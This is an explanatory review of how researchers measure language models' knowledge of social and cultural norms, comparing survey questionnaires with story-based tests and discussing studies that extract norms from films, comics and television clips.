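# Measuring how language models reason about social and cultural norms, using stories

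## Social norms and the ways to ask a model about them

A social norm is a shared expectation in a group about how people should or do behave in a situation. Some norms concern small matters, such as who pays for dinner, and others govern marriage, work and the care of parents. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions about all of these for users in many countries. Researchers want to know which norms the models can recognise and whose norms appear in their answers. Most studies have used questionnaires that social scientists wrote for people. A smaller group gives the model a story (a film plot, a folk tale, a conversation or a scenario of a few lines) and asks about the norms in it.

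One social norm is that people should look for work that interests them. A researcher could ask a model about it with a survey item, a made-up scenario or an open question about a film.

The survey item is answered with a number. In Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), which researchers use to compare national cultures, respondents think of an ideal job and rate how important it would be to "do work that is interesting", from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance). The ISSP (2024), an international survey programme, has much the same item about "an interesting job" in its questionnaire for 2025, and also puts the highest importance at 1. Researchers who give the item to a model may reword it to concern a typical member of a society. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking how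 important interesting work is to "an average Chinese". If the prompt offers only "1 to 5", without saying which end is high, the model may treat 5 as the highest importance, which would reverse the result.

The researcher might write a scenario in which Wei's parents find him a secure job at a bank, but he turns it down to repair violins, which he has always wanted to do. The researcher then asks the model whether Wei's choice was acceptable where he lives.

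To ask an open question, the researcher gives the model the plot of an existing film, such as a Chinese film in which a son leaves the family business, and asks what social norms the plot involves. The question does not mention interesting work, so the model may reply with a rule about jobs, obedience to parents, or something in the plot that the researcher had not noticed.

### Norms, values and morals

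The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes social norms as "the informal rules that govern behavior in groups and societies". It presents the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's influential account of why such rules persist, in which people prefer to follow a social norm only if they both expect others to follow it and believe others think it should be followed. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a common habit rather than a social norm, because people would do it regardless of what others did. Moral norms, in one common use of the term, also differ from social norms, because a person who has internalized a moral norm follows it unconditionally.

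What people do can differ from what they approve of. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) calls the typical behaviour in a setting the descriptive norm, and the behaviour that people approve or disapprove of the injunctive norm. An experiment in a hospital car park separated the two. Visitors returning to their cars found a handbill under the windscreen wiper, with no bin nearby. The experimenters had either cleaned the floor or littered it. On the clean floor 11% of visitors dropped the handbill, compared with 41% on the littered floor. When an accomplice first drew visitors' attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in front of them, the figures were 6% and 54%. Americans disapproved of littering throughout, so a correct statement of the injunctive norm would have been a poor basis for predicting what people did in the littered car park.

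A single word can introduce the same ambiguity into a test of a language model. In the question "Is it normal to leave work before the boss?", "normal" could mean common or socially approved, and in many offices the answer depends on which is meant.

A value is broader than a norm. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations and vary in importance, and lists ten basic ones, including security, achievement, tradition, benevolence and self-direction. People rank their values, but they do not usually rank norms. One value can support many norms. Achievement, for example, might underlie the expectations that pupils study hard and that employees seek promotion. A norm can also rest on several values, since people may look after their parents out of benevolence or respect for tradition. Schwartz adds that values conflict. For example, pursuing one's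 own success can get in the way of helping others. A country's average score on a value therefore does not determine what its people expect of a person in a particular situation.

Studies of language models often do not clearly separate values from norms. The survey item about interesting work measures a value, whereas the scenario and the film question concern norms. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the distinction in a footnote but say they largely set it aside.

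A story moral is a short general lesson a reader draws from a story. It may differ from the norms the story depicts. A film about a son who leaves the family business might have the moral "follow your own path", while the norm that drives the plot is that a son should not refuse his father. A model that reports only one of these gives an incomplete account of the film.

### Writing norms down

Researchers need a common form to compare the norms that people and models find in a story. They usually use the rule of thumb, a single sentence that joins a judgment to an action, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the format and collected 292,000 such rules about 104,000 everyday situations. One rule for the situation of wanting to call the police on one's neighbours is "It is expected that you report crimes". Most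 of the people who wrote the rules lived in the United States, so the collection largely records American judgments.

Later studies adopted the format and guidelines for writing it. In Liu and colleagues' version, a rule must make sense to someone who has not read the story, be specific, and express a judgment. "It's kind to help people" is too vague, and a sentence that begins "Studies have shown" does not express a judgment. These requirements make rules easy to compare, but they leave out much of what a story supplies, such as who is acting, towards whom, and where. The blender rule, for example, includes the hour but not whether anyone else is at home.

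*NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of 155,000 norms that ties each behaviour to a setting, to the roles of the people in it, to attributes such as age or religion, and to conditions such as the time or the country. Drinking coffee is fine for a customer in a café, but not for a barista at work or a child in a classroom. A behaviour can also be acceptable under each of two conditions but not under both together. For example, it is usually acceptable to drink a soda while working, and for a waiter to drink a soda, but not for a waiter to drink one while working. Ziems and colleagues collected cases like these by starting from a behaviour and asking annotators to name situations in which it would be "expected", "okay" or "unexpected".

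Those labels merge the two kinds of norm that Cialdini and colleagues distinguished. An action can be labelled "expected" because duty requires it or because it is very likely, and "unexpected" because it is forbidden or just rare. A model could therefore predict the labels well without learning to tell the two kinds of norm apart. The annotators were all English speakers in the United States, even for norms about other countries. One marked honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, while another, who did not know the custom, marked it as unexpected. When other people checked a sample of the collection, they judged only about 55% of the situations correct by majority vote. That is low for an answer key, though some of the disagreement reflects real differences in what people expect.

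### Starting from a list or from a story

In a top-down test, researchers start from a fixed list of values or norms and ask the model about each one. These lists come mainly from surveys. According to EUI's *World Values Survey* page, the World Values Survey has used a common questionnaire with national samples in over 90 countries since 1981, and its eighth wave began in January 2024. Researchers have also used Hofstede's questionnaire and the Global Attitudes Survey of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

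Giving such a survey to a model is simple. The researcher pastes in the question and its answer options and records the model's choice, often many times over, because a model can answer the same question differently on each run. This yields a distribution of answers that the researcher can set beside the distribution among people in each country. A common measure of the gap is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ is the people's distribution, $Q$ the model's and $M$ the average of the two, then

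$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no answer. If half the people choose option 1 and half choose option 2, while the model always chooses 1, the divergence is about 0.31. The measure does not account for the order of the options. If everyone answers 1, a model that always answers 2 has the same divergence as one that always answers 5, although on a scale of importance the second error is much worse.

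Liu and colleagues report that earlier studies using methods of this kind mostly found that models' answers were closest to those of North Americans, followed by those of people in other Western English-speaking countries.

A bottom-up test gives the model a story and asks which norms the story involves. The film question about the son and the family business is an example. Liu and colleagues ran an experiment of the same design, in which people and GPT-4 wrote rules of thumb for the same film plots. The researcher does not decide in advance which norms will come up, but this also means there is no answer key. Someone has to read each norm and judge whether it is accurate, and whether it is specific to the culture in question or holds nearly everywhere.

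Constructed scenarios fall between the two. The one about Wei and his violins reads like a story, and the model has to work out which details matter. But the researcher started with a norm and wrote a story in which it is followed or broken. NormAd does this with norms of etiquette from many countries. Every story then has a known answer, but the test covers only norms that somebody had already listed. A folk tale or a film may involve several conflicting norms, and its writer had no reason to make any of them easy to find.

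### Four things that "norm reasoning" can mean

Papers on this subject use phrases such as "reasoning about social norms" for tasks that differ a good deal. With Wei's story, a researcher could test whether a model can:

- state the norm, by saying what people around Wei expect of a son in his position;
- judge whether an act fits it, by deciding whether Wei broke the norm that children defer to their parents about careers;
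- predict how people in a society would judge the act, for example what share of Chinese adults would disapprove;
- follow the norm in its own advice, when a user with the same parents and the same job offer asks what to do.

A right answer means something different in each case. Readers who know the culture can check a stated norm, and researchers can check a prediction against a survey. Advice is the hardest to score, because a good adviser might explain the norm and then help the user break it.

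A model that does well at one of these tasks may do badly at another. In the film-plot experiment, raters found the norms GPT-4 wrote less stereotyped than the ones people wrote. But when Liu and colleagues asked the model to rate "It is bad to work all of the time" as a Chinese person would, its most likely answer was disagreement, which reflects a stereotype. Chinese raters moderately agreed with the statement.

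People show similar gaps between their own judgments and their forecasts of other people's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Models learn from text in which people give their own judgments and guess at other people's, so a model's forecast could repeat a widespread mistake about what others think.

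It is equally uncertain whether a model that knows a norm will use it when giving advice. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) separates tests of whether a model knows cultural facts from tests of whether its responses show that knowledge, and lists the shortage of the second kind among the limitations that researchers in the field report. A multiple-choice score on Chinese family norms is weak evidence about what a model will tell a user like Wei.

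### Cultural prompting and automatic scoring

Cultural prompting means telling the model to answer as someone from a named country or culture, for instance by starting the question with "As someone with an Iranian cultural background". Researchers use it because models asked a question in English with no cultural context tend to answer as if it came from a Western country, often the United States, according to earlier work summarised by Liu and colleagues. Some prompts instead ask the model to predict how people from that country would answer. Both versions usually treat a country as a culture. Zhou and colleagues found that 36% of the 57 papers they surveyed used nationality this way, and many of those papers listed this as a limitation because no nation is culturally uniform.

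Open answers are slow to score by hand, and two automatic methods are common. Embedding similarity compares texts by meaning. A model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the score is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Texts on the same subject score close to 1 even when they share few words. This helps a researcher match a model's norm with a differently worded one from a person, or see whether a model's answers for ten countries are nearly the same. But the score can reflect subject more than judgment, so "It is rude to refuse a gift" and "It is polite to refuse a gift" may score as similar although they state opposite norms.

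A model judge is a language model that scores another model's answers. The researcher gives it the answer and a set of criteria, sometimes with a reference answer, and it returns a grade or a label. It can detect contradictions, such as two conflicting sentences about gifts, and grade thousands of answers in an afternoon. But a judge trained on much the same text as the model being tested may have the same gaps in knowledge, and so may accept a bland or mistaken account of an Iranian norm. Researchers can check for this by having people from the culture grade a sample of the same answers.

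## Arguments for and against using stories instead of lists

A test built on stories takes more work than a questionnaire, because someone has to find or write the stories and the answers take longer to grade. Researchers who think the extra work is worthwhile argue that a model's stated values may not match its behaviour, that a list item leaves out details that a norm depends on, and that people learn many of their norms from stories.

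### Stated values and conduct

The first argument for stories, from Liu and colleagues, is that a language model's survey answers are a poor guide to its other responses. Social scientists designed surveys for people, and a survey of values is a guide to conduct only if respondents act roughly as they answer. Liu and colleagues think people mostly do, allowing for some wish to look good. But they argue that a language model has no consistent persona, because its developers optimised it to produce human-like responses. A researcher interested in its other responses should therefore give it a situation to respond to.

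The premise about people is weaker than it sounds. In *Talk Is Cheap*, Jerolmack and Khan (2014) call inferring what people do from what they say the "attitudinal fallacy". In one of their examples, from the 1930s, Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple and visited 251 hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, only one of which turned them away. Six months later, he asked the same businesses whether they would accept a Chinese guest, and only one said yes. In *Attitudes versus actions*, Dockery and Bedeian (1989) attribute the discrepancy to the questionnaire, which in their view failed to measure the owners' true attitudes.

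In a later example, Pager and Quillian asked employers about hiring a black ex-offender described in a short vignette. The answers implied a callback rate of 61.7%, but the rate was 14.7% when such men applied for real jobs. *Do Employers “Walk the Talk” After All?* later used the study to illustrate how to draw inferences from underpowered designs, so the study may be weak evidence on whether individual employers' answers predicted their own behaviour. The gap between the two rates is still very large, and it is a problem for the argument for stories, because a vignette is a constructed scenario and using one did not make the answers realistic.

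People and models may not differ much in how closely their choices match the values they endorse. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 Americans a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values, followed by everyday dilemmas in which each option expressed a different value. The correlation between the values they endorsed and the values they chose was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models.

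The claim that models lack a persona also needs qualifying. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave each of 25 models 300 items about chatbot behaviour 30 times. The models described themselves very consistently, but when 151 people rated samples of their responses, the average correlation between self-description and rating was only 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the raters found it slightly more guarded than average. So a model can describe itself consistently even when its description is a poor guide to its behaviour.

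Models' self-ratings can also differ from the advice they give. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 scenarios in which a user asks what to do. All 25 tested models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but in scenarios on which people disagreed, most of the models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

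The size of the mismatch may also vary by country. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked models whether they agreed with a value in a given country, then had them choose between an action that expressed the value and one that opposed it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 for the United States, 0.54 for Nigeria and 0.47 for the Philippines. Several other models also scored lower for African and Asian countries, which are often the ones researchers most want to check.

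Models can give inconsistent answers even when they are asked about situations. In Huang and colleagues' study, models' questionnaire scores varied by about 9% across rewordings of the prompt, and their choices in the dilemmas varied by 2.5%. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested larger changes on a more realistic task, in which models compared cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach shifted its preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. The study used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models may be more consistent.

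This evidence is a good reason to test a model in the situations where people will use it. Chatbots give advice, so a scenario that ends with a request for advice comes close to observing the behaviour itself, which a vignette about hiring cannot do. The evidence gives much less support to asking a model what norms a film involves, because the answer is another statement about norms, and the model's advice to users might not reflect it.

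### Roles, settings and exceptions

The second argument, that a story gives all respondents the same situation to judge, is probably the strongest. Whether an act is acceptable often depends on who does it, where, and with what excuse. A questionnaire item has to be short, so respondents must imagine the missing details, and two respondents who imagine different situations are not judging the same norm.

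Jerolmack and Khan describe a small town in Kansas where residents publicly said that drinking was wrong and voted to keep the town "dry", although many drank moderately at home. An item such as "Drinking alcohol is wrong" would probably get the public answer. With stories, researchers could describe someone drinking at home or at a church supper, and ask about each.

Details can also change what people recommend. In one of Taubenfeld and colleagues' scenarios, a manager's team is panicking about layoffs, and the manager is just as frightened. Nine out of ten people advised hiding the fear. Claude Sonnet 4 advised admitting it, arguing that vulnerability builds trust. That might be good advice between friends, but a general item about showing one's feelings would not distinguish talking to a friend from managing a frightened team.

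A list can also include conditions, as NORMBANK's example of the waiter and the soda does, so the argument that lists leave out conditions applies mainly to short lists. Long lists become unmanageable, since ten roles, ten settings and ten circumstances make a thousand versions of each norm. But a single story covers only one of those versions, and it does not show which detail the model relied on. To find out whether the manager's position mattered, a researcher would have to change it and keep everything else the same.

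### Lessons that readers must infer

*Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) draws on a long line of narrative theory which holds that cultures pass on norms through stories and readers work out the lessons for themselves. In Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, a hard-working ant refuses to share its food. One reader may conclude that hard work pays off, while a more collectivist reader may conclude that those with plenty should share. The psychologist Jerome Bruner argues more broadly, in *The Narrative Construction of Reality* (1991), that people organise their experience and memory of human affairs mainly as narrative, a form they learn from their culture.

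If that is right, part of knowing a culture's norms is being able to infer them from its stories. A list cannot test this ability because it gives the norms directly.

The main weakness of the argument for stories is that its premises are about how people learn. A model may have learned a norm from a guidebook and be able to apply it, even if it interprets fables badly. A model may also interpret famous fables and films correctly just by repeating one of the many discussions of them on the web, so little-known stories make a better test.

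### "Pop", "soda" and statements about a group

Zhou and colleagues raise a problem for much of the data that researchers use to teach or test cultural knowledge. Their argument depends on indexicality, a term from linguistics for the way a word or habit points to a social identity. Americans in the Midwest tend to call a fizzy, sugary drink "pop", while many others say "soda". Asking for a pop is therefore evidence that the speaker comes from the Midwest, whether or not she intends it to be. This is a first-order index. Americans have noticed the pattern, and the belief that Midwesterners say "pop" has itself become part of American culture. Zhou and colleagues call this kind of association a higher-order index.

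Several research groups have mined social media and other web pages for cultural knowledge, which they store as statements of the form "in group G, belief B is widely accepted". People make such statements about patterns they have noticed. A Midwesterner ordering lunch has no reason to explain what people in her region call her drink, but a newcomer posting about culture shock may well explain it. The collected statements therefore record what the writers believe about G. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this mining can only produce stereotypes in the sense defined by the linguist William Labov, who used the term for linguistic forms that people discuss in this way.

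A stereotype in this sense can be true, like the one about "pop", or out of date. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers in terms that date from the city's immigrant, working-class past, although many residents now work in health care or universities. The method also misses norms that nobody thinks to mention. Zhou and colleagues still consider the collections useful as evidence of how the writers see the world.

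"Only" may be too strong. A grandmother explaining a wedding custom to her grandchildren also makes statements about her culture, and she may mention things no outsider has noticed. But readers can seldom tell from a web page whether its writer is an insider or an outsider.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at the limitations researchers acknowledged in 57 papers from 2022 to 2024. The most common was limited coverage of cultures, at 40%, while 12% mentioned that their data were static even though cultures change. The 12% figure surely understates the problem, since it leaves out papers that used a fixed dataset without commenting on it.

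Using nationality as a proxy for culture, as 36% of the papers did, raises a different problem, because people within a nation differ by region, class, religion and age. Studies of stories mostly use the same proxy. Liu and colleagues sorted films by the country that produced them, and Wu and Piper paired languages with nations, such as Portuguese with Brazil. A film shows whether its characters are farmers or surgeons, but averaging the results for "India" loses that information. Zhou and colleagues suggest defining the users of a particular application instead. For a healthcare chatbot, patients' knowledge of medicine may matter more than their nationality.

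### Whether stories avoid the problem

A story can show conduct without comment, so it can include the unspoken knowledge that mined statements leave out. If a character in a film set in Minnesota asks for a pop and nobody remarks on it, the scene contains the first-order index itself. Characters may also take off their shoes at the door or serve the grandfather first, though the screenwriter may never have thought of these habits as norms.

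Plot summaries also leave out most everyday customs, such as those about shoes, because a couple of hundred words only have room for what the summariser found worth telling. Liu and colleagues took their plots from English Wikipedia, and they acknowledge that Western editors may have written some of them. An outsider's summary of an Iranian film partly reflects how the outsider sees Iran. Wu and Piper reduced this risk by using 14 language editions of Wikipedia, though local summarisers also skip what seems ordinary to them.

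Scenarios that start from a list are even further from how people actually behave. Shen and colleagues used a language model to write 14,784 actions, one for each combination of 12 countries, 11 topics, 56 values and a positive or negative attitude to the value. In one, a person who values social power chooses the family's health care provider and makes sure everyone complies. Nobody observed this happening, and any local detail comes from the model's associations with the country, which it learned largely from what people have written about it. Annotators with relevant cultural backgrounds judged 88% of a sample of 90 actions correct, but this does not show that people in those countries behave this way.

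The question can also bring the problem back. Suppose a model reads an Iranian story and must then state a norm that Iranians accept. Its answer has the form "in group G, belief B is accepted", and the model can supply a familiar belief about Iran without using the story.

Zhou and colleagues recommend studying exchanges in which people contest a norm. They quote one between two Latina high-school students from rival gangs. Lupe asks in Spanish what Patricia is looking at, and Patricia tells her not to speak Spanish to her because Lupe's Spanish is not good enough. The quarrel makes sense only if both girls treat good Spanish as a sign of being truly Mexican, though neither states this as a rule.

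### Unusual events and disagreeing readers

Liu and colleagues concede that films may over-represent unusual events. Bruner's theory of narrative suggests a reason, which is that stories involve "canonicity and breach", or the expected course of events and a departure from it. Hyvärinen (2016) examines these terms at length in *Expectations and experientiality*. A film about a son who joins the family business, likes it and retires would contain no breach, and few people would pay to see it. The usual reply to the objection, which follows from the same idea, is that a breach makes sense only against an expectation. If a father is furious when his son leaves the business, his reaction shows the audience what sons are supposed to do. Films can therefore help identify norms of approval, but they should not be used to estimate how often sons leave.

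A story may also condemn an act, admire it, or take no position. A model that assumes every depicted act is acceptable would learn from a gangster film that it is acceptable to shoot informers. Defenders of stories can answer that telling approval from condemnation is part of the skill they want to test. But then the grader needs to know the right reading, and Bruner holds that a text has no unique correct interpretation. Stories also don't represent everyone equally. Ewick and Silbey, in *Subversive Stories and Hegemonic Tales*, argue that social norms govern which stories people tell and when, and that some stories help preserve existing inequalities. A country's best-known films may present the norms of its more powerful groups.

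Readers disagree about the moral of a story, and most of the disagreement is between individuals rather than between language groups. Wu and Piper collected 588 morals from readers in 14 languages and scored how similar they were in meaning. Morals given for the same story by readers of different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. The average was only 0.011 higher for readers of the same language, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. With two or three readers per story, a researcher could easily mistake one person's taste for a cultural difference.

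When people read a story differently, the best response is to collect more readings and report how much they vary. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked ten people about each scenario and sampled each model 20 times. In scenarios where people split evenly, the models still gave the same recommendation more than 90% of the time on average. Scoring the models against a single "correct" answer per scenario would have hidden this difference.

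The hardest objection to answer is that responses to stories are difficult to score. Taubenfeld and colleagues let models answer freely but told them to commit to one course of action, then had a model judge match each answer to one of two prepared actions. The judge's labels agreed with the researchers' in all 100 cases they checked. This works because the scenario offers two clear choices, which a film plot does not. When a model judge has to rate something vaguer, it may share the tested models' point of view. Contreras found that models' descriptions of their own responsiveness to users correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. "Thick" evaluation, in which the model answers in its own words, has the same problem.

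### What surveys record better

A survey of a representative sample of Indians can estimate what share disapprove of marrying outside one's religion, which no number of films can do. Surveys also repeat the same question across countries and decades, so they can show how opinion changes. Respondents usually give their own views rather than describe what their group believes, so Zhou and colleagues' argument about mined statements has less force against their answers.

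Jerolmack and Khan's criticism does not apply to this use of surveys. They object to treating answers as a substitute for conduct, but accept them as evidence of what people say they think. The evidence on whether answers predict conduct is also mixed. Jerolmack and Khan report that attitudes and behaviour correlate at up to 0.85 in studies of voting, and *Interviews and Inference* (Tavory, 2020) cites a reply by the sociologist Stephen Vaisey that what people say still correlates fairly highly with what they later do. For a norm of approval, stated opinion is much of what the researcher wants to know.

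The case for questionnaires is weaker when a model fills them in. Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the option's text instead of its number. Either change often moved models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries above lives in others when it had to choose, but it chose a neutral option every time it was given one. Khan and colleagues want researchers to vary the format of such tests before drawing conclusions, though they do not call the tests invalid.

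Researchers can avoid some of this by using survey results as an answer key for a model's predictions, or as training data, without treating the model as a respondent. Even then, matching the averages is not enough. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared models with people on the World Values Survey and found that high average agreement did not guarantee that answers to different questions were related in the same way. A model could, for instance, give the right averages for the importance of religion and for attitudes to divorce, yet miss that the people who care most about religion are also the ones who object to divorce.

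## Norms extracted from films, folk tales and conversations

Researchers can also use a model to extract norms from thousands of films or conversations, rather than testing its answers about one story. They then compare the norms between cultures.

An early study, *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019), took examples of good and bad behaviour from a comic strip instead of writing norms down. *Goofus & Gallant*, which has run in an American children's magazine since 1940, shows two characters in the same everyday situations. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the character's name works as a label for the action. The researchers took 1,387 sentences from recent strips, replaced the names with pronouns, and trained classifiers on half of the sentences to tell Gallant's behaviour from Goofus's. The best classifier, built on the language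 model BERT, labelled 90.8% of the other half correctly, compared with 61.4% without training on the strip. Twenty people who tried the task matched the strip's labels 81.8% of the time.

Frazier and colleagues then tested the classifiers on *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook of plots for writers, and on fans' summaries of science fiction such as *Star Wars*. American crowd workers supplied the correct labels. With no further training, the BERT classifier scored 74.1% on *Plotto* and 65.0% on science fiction. After some training on each new source, it reached 83.8% and 87.4%.

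The error figures that Frazier and colleagues report imply that about three-quarters of the *Plotto* sentences had the same label, so a classifier that gave every sentence that label would have matched the 74.1%. The predictions still correlated with the labels at 0.34, so some of what the classifier learned from the comic transferred. The labels may also have measured a different kind of norm, because the crowd workers considered whether the behaviour was surprising, which is closer to a descriptive norm, while the comic teaches children what they ought to do.

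The classifier classified one sentence at a time by American standards, and it could not identify which norm someone had broken. Later language models could generate a description of the norm, so researchers could collect norms from unlabelled stories.

### From a collection of stories to a list of norms

Most later studies use some version of this procedure:

1. Choose a corpus, meaning a collection of texts, for each culture.
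2. Find the passages where a norm is likely to show.
3. Give each passage to a model and ask it to state the norm.
4. Have people who know the culture check a sample of the results.
5. Group the norms by meaning and name each group.
6. Compare how common each group is in each culture.

The second step is important for films because no norm is at issue in most of their dialogue. In *Social Norms in Cinema*, Rai, Zaveri and colleagues (2025) searched for shame and pride, which usually signal a norm. People tend to express shame when someone has broken an expectation and pride when someone has met it.

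They collected English subtitles for 5,435 films released since 1990, about half from Hollywood and half from Bollywood, India's mainly Hindi-language film industry. They extracted the passages that contained "shame", "proud" or a related word, along with the lines before and after, and one of them read the results to remove phrases such as "what a shame". Pride was about equally common in the two industries, with 2,999 passages from Bollywood and 2,805 from Hollywood, but shame was much more common in Bollywood, with 5,409 passages compared with 1,221 from Hollywood.

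For each passage, Rai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify who was being shamed or feeling proud, that person's gender, and the reason. In one Bollywood scene, for example, a character tells a sister-in-law that she will now have "a place of pride in this family" because her husband has started working. GPT-4 returned 10,445 reasons, which Rai and colleagues treat as social expectations. The reasons for shame included eavesdropping and giving birth to a girl in Bollywood films, and not returning calls after intimacy in Hollywood films.

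A reason such as "giving birth to a girl child" gives the cause of the shame, but the reader has to supply the norm behind it. It also leaves out whether the film approves of the shaming.

Rai and colleagues first considered grouping the reasons by Schwartz's ten values, but found that the same reason could express different values in different places. Refusing to marry, for example, was a failure to conform in India but an act of self-direction in the United States. They instead used a clustering algorithm, which compared the reasons by embedding similarity and kept merging the closest groups until those that remained were a set distance apart. They then read the ten reasons nearest the middle of each group and named the group. This produced 24 themes for shame and 15 for pride.

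Comparing raw counts would be misleading, because Bollywood supplied far more shame passages. They therefore compared each theme's share of an industry's reasons. Their counts give these shares for some of the themes that differed significantly:

| Theme | Bollywood | Hollywood |
|---|---|---|
| Shame: lack of accountability | 10.9% | 15.7% |
| Shame: poverty | 5.4% | 9.1% |
| Shame: inappropriate sexual behaviour | 6.6% | 2.8% |
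| Shame: gender roles | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| Pride: duty | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Pride: a son's achievements | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| Pride: ethnic or linguistic identity | 6.1% | 0.4% |

Rai and colleagues think these contrasts fit the usual description of India as collectivist and the United States as individualist. Most of the gaps are only a few percentage points, though, and promiscuity and immodesty, which one might expect to differ, made up about the same share of the reasons for shame in both industries.

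They also compared the words in these passages with those in other dialogue from the same industry. Passages about shame had more "I", past tense and words for sadness in Hollywood, and more "you", present tense and words for anger in Bollywood. Hollywood characters seem more likely to admit to shame, and Bollywood characters to tell someone else to feel it. Pride went with "I" and "my" in Hollywood and with "we" and "our" in Bollywood. The correlations for these pronouns are small, at most about 0.16, but useful because this part of the analysis did not rely on GPT-4.

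Rai and colleagues conclude that both Bollywood and Hollywood shame women more than men. The difference is in the proportion of passages that concern shame rather than pride, which was 79% for women and 68% for men in Bollywood, and 51% and 43% in Hollywood. In absolute numbers, men received more shame and more pride, because these scenes have more male characters. In both industries, women were shamed mostly over sexuality and men over incompetence.

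### Errors that differ between cultures

All the comparisons between themes depend on GPT-4 having understood the scenes. To check this, an Indian annotator read 100 of the Bollywood passages and an American annotator read 100 of the Hollywood ones. The Indian annotator judged 11% of the reasons wrong and another 9% ambiguous, compared with 2% and 1% for the American annotator.

With samples this small, the true error rates could be anywhere from about 6% to 19% for Bollywood and from under 1% to 7% for Hollywood. Each industry had only one annotator, so the Indian annotator may also have been stricter. But GPT-4 may well be more accurate on American films, since its training data presumably included far more about them and it was given the Bollywood dialogue only in translation.

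Unequal error can create a difference between cultures where there is none. Suppose a theme's true share of the reasons is $p$, the model gets a fraction $e$ of all reasons wrong, and a fraction $q$ of its wrong answers land in that theme. If errors are equally likely for every theme, then

$$\text{observed share}=(1-e)\,p+e\,q$$

When GPT-4 misreads a scene, it might fall back on a familiar idea about the culture, which could create a false difference between the industries. Suppose family honour accounts for 5% of the reasons in both industries, and half of GPT-4's errors are wrongly assigned to that theme. With error rates of 11% for Bollywood and 2% for Hollywood, the observed shares would be 9.95% and 5.9%. Errors alone would produce this gap of about four points, which is slightly larger than the gap for inappropriate sexual behaviour in the table. If the errors were instead spread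 evenly over the 24 themes, both shares would stay close to 5%.

So it matters where the errors fall, and eleven wrong answers are too few to show this. Adding more films would not help, because a larger corpus reduces only random error and would make a false gap of four points more statistically significant. Researchers would need to check many more passages in each theme and culture, since a sample of 100 passages spread over 39 themes averages fewer than three per theme.

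Agreement between the themes and what psychologists say about India and the United States is also little reassurance, because GPT-4 was trained on those psychologists' work, and a model guessing from stereotypes would produce the same match. The word counts are better evidence for the contrast over sexual behaviour, since words about women and about sex were associated with shame in Bollywood but not in Hollywood.

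The prompts may have added to the problem. Rai and colleagues told GPT-4 which society it was studying and gave it two worked examples, which differed by industry. One Indian example was about parents who could not marry off their daughters, and one American example was about a man who had not repaid a loan. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may have introduced bias, and one theme seems to show it. "Doing the 'right' thing" contains 82 reasons for pride from Hollywood and none from Bollywood, the most statistically significant difference they found. It is hard to believe that no character in 2,738 Bollywood films was proud of doing the right thing. The sample reasons listed for this theme all begin with "for", as in "for having courage", and so does one of the example answers in the Hollywood prompt. The algorithm may have grouped these reasons because GPT-4 phrased them the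 same way. An easy test would be to run each industry's passages through the other's prompt.

Rai and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could recognise shame that nobody mentions. They gave it 100 passages from each industry without the words for shame or pride, and it found shame in 20 of the Bollywood passages and 5 of the Hollywood ones. Two annotators both agreed with it in only 4 of the 20 and 1 of the 5. Some of the disagreement arises because people often differ on whether a speaker feels shame or guilt. Rai and colleagues then used only passages that name the emotion. This was sensible, but the method therefore misses norms that characters enforce with a look or a silence, and it will find more norms in films whose characters name these emotions more often.

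*VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in quality between cultures, using 15-second clips from four American television shows, including *Friends* and *Suits*, and four comparable Chinese ones. For each clip, Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro generated a norm, a judgment of whether the characters followed or broke it, and evidence from the speech and the picture. Three annotators from the relevant country then checked each answer. They changed 18% to 26% of the entries for the American shows and 42% to 53% for the Chinese ones.

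These rates probably overstate the difference in Gemini's accuracy between American and Chinese items. All three annotators agreed on 54% of the American items but only 14% of the Chinese ones, and on 41% of the Chinese items all three gave different answers. Some of their changes must therefore reflect their own disagreement. Even so, Gemini's uncorrected list would have been much less reliable for China.

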